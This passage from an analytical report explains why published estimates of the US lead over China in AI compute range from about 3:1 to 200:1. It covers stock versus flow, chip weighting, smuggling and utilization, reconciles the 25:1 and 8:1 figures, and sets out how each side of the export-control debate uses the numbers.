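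| 21 to 49 to 1 | Institute for Progress | American and Chinese shares of new compute | B300e, FP8 or FP4 | Flow, 2026 | No exports to China or smuggling | Range reflects the format |
| 25 to 1 | Epoch AI, Huawei report | Nvidia, Huawei | H100e, 8-bit | Flow, 2026 | Company output | At least 17 to 1 |
| 20, 25 and 50 to 1 | McGuire, aggressive case | Nvidia, Huawei | TPP | Flow, 2025, 2026 and 2027 | Company output | Median case for 2027 is 100 to 1 |
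| 10 to 100 to 1 | Lin Junyang | American compute, "ours" | Not stated | Not stated, January 2026 | Not stated | A factor of ten |
| Nearly 200 to 1 | Epoch AI, Huawei report | Nvidia, Huawei with Chinese-made HBM | H100e, 8-bit | Flow, 2026 | Part of Huawei's output | Depends on Chinese HBM supply |

Every ratio of 20 to 1 or more with a stated basis describes one year's production, and every ratio below 20 describes a stock.

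Few sources publish a range for the ratio itself. Dividing the top of one country's range by the bottom of the other's would exaggerate the uncertainty, because some errors move both countries' estimates in the same direction. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives the example of an error in the total number of Nvidia chips, which raises or lowers every owner's estimate.

### Stock against flow

Suppose two countries own all the world's AI chips. Country B had a third of the stock at the end of last year but receives only a twentieth of this year's output. The world's stock triples this year, as it did in 2025. Output then grows 2.5-fold next year. Epoch AI researcher Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute sold each quarter has grown at that annual rate since 2024.

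| | Country A | Country B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of last year | 200 | 100 | 2 to 1 |
| This year's output | 570 | 30 | 19 to 1 |
| Stock at the end of this year | 770 | 130 | 5.9 to 1 |
| Next year's output | 1,425 | 75 | 19 to 1 |
| Stock at the end of next year | 2,195 | 205 | 10.7 to 1 |

At the end of this year, an analyst could correctly report a lead of either 5.9 to 1 or 19 to 1, depending on whether the ratio is of stocks or flows. The stock ratio compares how much work each country can do now. The flow ratio indicates what the stock ratio will approach within a few years, because output is growing so fast.

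The same change appears in the customs data, but it is smaller. According to 何, the United States received 72% of all compute acquired since 2022 and 78% of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026.

### Changing one choice at a time

The table ranks the choices by their largest effect on one starting estimate when a single choice is changed at a time. That estimate is a US lead of 10 to 1 by location, which ChinaTalk's figures give if every chip outside China counts as American.

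| Change | US lead | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Count chips without weighting them | 3 to 1 | ÷ 3.3 |
| Count 2026 additions instead of the stock | 20 to 29 to 1 | × 2 to 2.9 |
| Let Huawei's chips represent all of China's | 26 to 1 | × 2.6 |
| Weight by memory bandwidth | 5 to 5.5 to 1 | ÷ 1.8 to 2 |
| Use the high or low end of Epoch AI's smuggling range | 5.7 or 11 to 1 | ÷ 1.7 or × 1.1 |
| Count by user instead of location | 6 to 1 | ÷ 1.7 |
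| Use FP4 wherever a chip supports it | 13 to 15.5 to 1 | × 1.3 to 1.5 |
| Exclude chips in third countries | 7.9 to 1 | ÷ 1.3 |
| Discount Chinese-made chips by 40% for lower utilization | 12.5 to 1 | × 1.25 |
| Leave out Chinese designers other than Huawei | 11 to 1 | × 1.1 |

The world bought about 13.3 million H100e in 2025, and 2.5-fold growth would bring the 2026 total to about 33 million. China's 2026 additions come to about 1.1 million H100e from Huawei, other Chinese designers and the few H200s that entered the mainland. Smuggling could add another 500,000. The lead over China in new compute is therefore about 20 to 1 with smuggled chips and 29 to 1 without them.

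Some published ratios count only Huawei's chips on the Chinese side. This has a large effect if the ratio is meant to cover all AI compute in China, because Huawei's chips supply only 39% of it in H100 equivalents, but little effect if it is meant to cover only chips designed by Chinese companies. A comparison of Nvidia with Huawei also leaves out Google, whose 2025 output McGuire puts at 34% of Nvidia's compute, and Cambricon, whose 300,000 chips in his aggressive case would equal 12% of Huawei's. Adding both companies would widen the American lead by about a fifth.

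Measuring chips by memory bandwidth doubles the Chinese total to 3.6 million H100 equivalents. H20s account for 1.79 million of these, Huawei chips for about 0.9 million and all other chips for roughly 0.9 million. The American total rises by less than 10%, even if all the H100s and H200s Nvidia has disclosed selling outside China were H200s.

**Smuggling** is the largest source of uncertainty about the chips inside China. ChinaTalk's median estimate is 452,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI notes that its median falls well within the other published ranges, and that the other medians fall within its own. Choosing one median over another therefore changes the US–China ratio little, but using the high end of Epoch AI's range nearly halves it.

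**Number format.** By October 2025 Nvidia had sold about 3 million Blackwells outside China, or roughly 7.5 million H100e. Measuring throughput at FP4 doubles the figure for a B200 and triples it for a B300, which adds 7.5 million to 15 million H100e to the American total. China's total gains only from its smuggled Blackwells. The effect is larger for compute produced in 2026, when more chips support FP4, which is why the Institute for Progress's range is so wide.

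**Utilization.** A discount on Chinese-made chips affects the ratio less than its size suggests, because those chips provide only half of the compute inside China:

**New ratio = old ratio ÷ (1 − domestic share × discount)**

If Chinese-made chips supply 50% of China's compute, discounting them by 40% raises the US lead from 10 times to 12.5 times, or by a quarter. Even if those chips were useless, the lead would only double. In a count by user, rented chips reduce the domestic share to 32%, so the same discount raises the lead by only 15%. In a comparison of Nvidia with Huawei, the domestic share is 100%, so the lead rises by two-thirds. Analysts who apply one general "software penalty" to every ratio will therefore overcorrect most of them.

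The effects compound when several of an analyst's choices shift the ratio in the same direction. Weighting by bandwidth, counting by user and taking the high end of the smuggling range together reduce the US lead from 10:1 to less than 3:1. Each choice is defensible for someone studying how much inference Chinese companies could run.

Comparing individual labs changes the ratio again. Parrack puts the national lead at 9 to 1 but estimates that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. CSIS argues that this comparison matters most, because China needs only one lab with enough chips to match the largest American training runs. AI Futures Project similarly describes a scenario in which China gathers 10% of the world's compute into a single national effort. That is at least as much as the scenario assigns to OpenAI and two-thirds of what it assigns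 to Google.

### How 25 to 1 and 8 to 1 can both be right

Epoch AI's ratio of 25 to 1 and Pilz and Khan's ratio of 8.1 to 1 both describe 2026. The seven rows of arithmetic below reconcile them. The totals combine estimates from several groups and are in millions of H100e.

| What the ratio counts | American side | Chinese side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Output of Nvidia and Huawei in 2026 | 23 | 0.88 | 26 to 1 |
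| 2. Output of all designers | 32.4 | 1.06 | 31 to 1 |
| 3. New chips by destination, outside and inside China | 31.9 | 1.6 | 20 to 1 |
| 4. All chips to date, outside and inside China | 49.7 | 3.6 | 14 to 1 |
| 5. All chips inside the United States and China | 40 | 3.6 | 11 to 1 |
| 6. The same, with chips rented abroad added for China | 40 | 5.3 | 7.5 to 1 |
| 7. The same, with American companies' chips abroad added | 43 | 5.3 | 8.1 to 1 |

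Row 2 adds other designers, which widens the gap because Google, Amazon and AMD produce far more than Huawei's Chinese rivals. The gap narrows in row 3, which counts smuggled chips and H200s on the Chinese side instead of the American side. Row 4 adds chips from earlier years, when China received a larger share.

Row 5 excludes chips in third countries by assuming that the United States has 75% of the world's stock, between the 72% and 78% in the customs data. The result matches Pilz and Khan's ratio by location of about 11 to 1. Row 6 adds 1.7 million H100e, the low end of the 1.7 to 2.5 million that Pilz and Khan project Chinese companies to rent.

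The 43 million in row 7 was calculated from the published ratio, so it is not independent evidence for that ratio. The ratio is still plausible, since it would require American companies to use 90% of the roughly 48 million H100e that companies outside China would be using.

Counting chips by destination and adding earlier years reduce the ratio most, each by about a third. The American lead is about 25 to 1 in production but about 8 to 1 in available compute, so using either figure for the other measure misstates the lead by a factor of about three.

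### How each side of the export-control debate uses the figures

Advocates of strict export controls tend to cite production. McGuire, who opposed H200 sales, calculates that even if Huawei increased its chip production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's. The Institute for Progress argues that because China cannot make enough chips to meet its own demand, American chips would add to China's compute instead of replacing Chinese ones.

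The strongest evidence for their position is the number of chips China would probably have bought without the controls. McGuire puts China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls at 20% to 25%. The same share of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 4.6 to 5.8 million H100e, about three times what China is adding from all sources. He also considered exports of three million H200s in 2026. In the totals above, those exports would reduce the American lead by location from 11:1 to about 6:1.

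People who want tighter enforcement often need the opposite, a figure that makes China's compute look large. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's total. Nanos and colleagues cite their figure of 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips to argue that smuggling is now undeniable. The two views are compatible, since Huawei's production can be tiny while smuggling is substantial.

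Critics of the controls emphasize China's progress. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who supports selective controls, told Congress that domestic chips made up 41% of China's market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023. He argued that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long run.

The critics' best argument is that a large lead in compute has produced only a small lead in AI models. Wang's essay puts the American lead in models at six to nine months, despite seven times the compute. Chan attributes China's progress to more efficient models, smuggled chips, overseas compute and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Parrack's estimates also support this argument, because research does not speed up in proportion to compute. He suggests that a lab with 3.5 times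 the compute might do research only about 1.9 times as fast.

Market share is weaker evidence of progress. If Chinese designers sell one million chips and Nvidia sells three million, the domestic share is 25%. A ban that cuts Nvidia's sales to one million raises the domestic share to 50%, even if Chinese designers make no more chips.

Huawei's production has grown from 530,000 H100e in 2025 to an estimated 880,000 in 2026. Critics of the export controls can correctly point out that this is growth of two-thirds in a year, and advocates that Nvidia is growing faster. The advocates have the stronger case on the controls' effect so far, since China would almost certainly have more compute without them. But these figures can't show whether the controls are speeding up Chinese chipmaking, because nobody knows how fast it would have grown otherwise.

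### Questions to ask about a new ratio

1. **Are the chips weighted?** If not, the ratio probably understates the American lead by a factor of about three.
2. **Do both sides use the same number format?** Check for sparse ratings, and for FP4 on one side only.
3. **Does the weight suit the work?** Peak throughput suits training, and memory bandwidth suits much of inference.
4. **Is it a stock or a flow, and for what date?** A stock ratio more than a year old leaves out most of today's compute.
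5. **Who is on each side?** "China" may mean Huawei alone, and "the United States" may mean Nvidia, five cloud companies or everyone outside China.
6. **Does it count chips by location, owner or user?** If it counts by user, check that rented chips appear only once.
7. **Which smuggling estimate does it use?** Recalculate the ratio with 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e through 2025.
8. **Does it already include utilization?** Apply a discount only to peak specifications, and only to the Chinese-made share.
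9. **How much of each country does the data cover?** Low coverage matters less than unequal coverage.
10. **Is the figure measured or projected?** Many ratios for 2026 date from 2025, before H200 sales to China began and then stopped.
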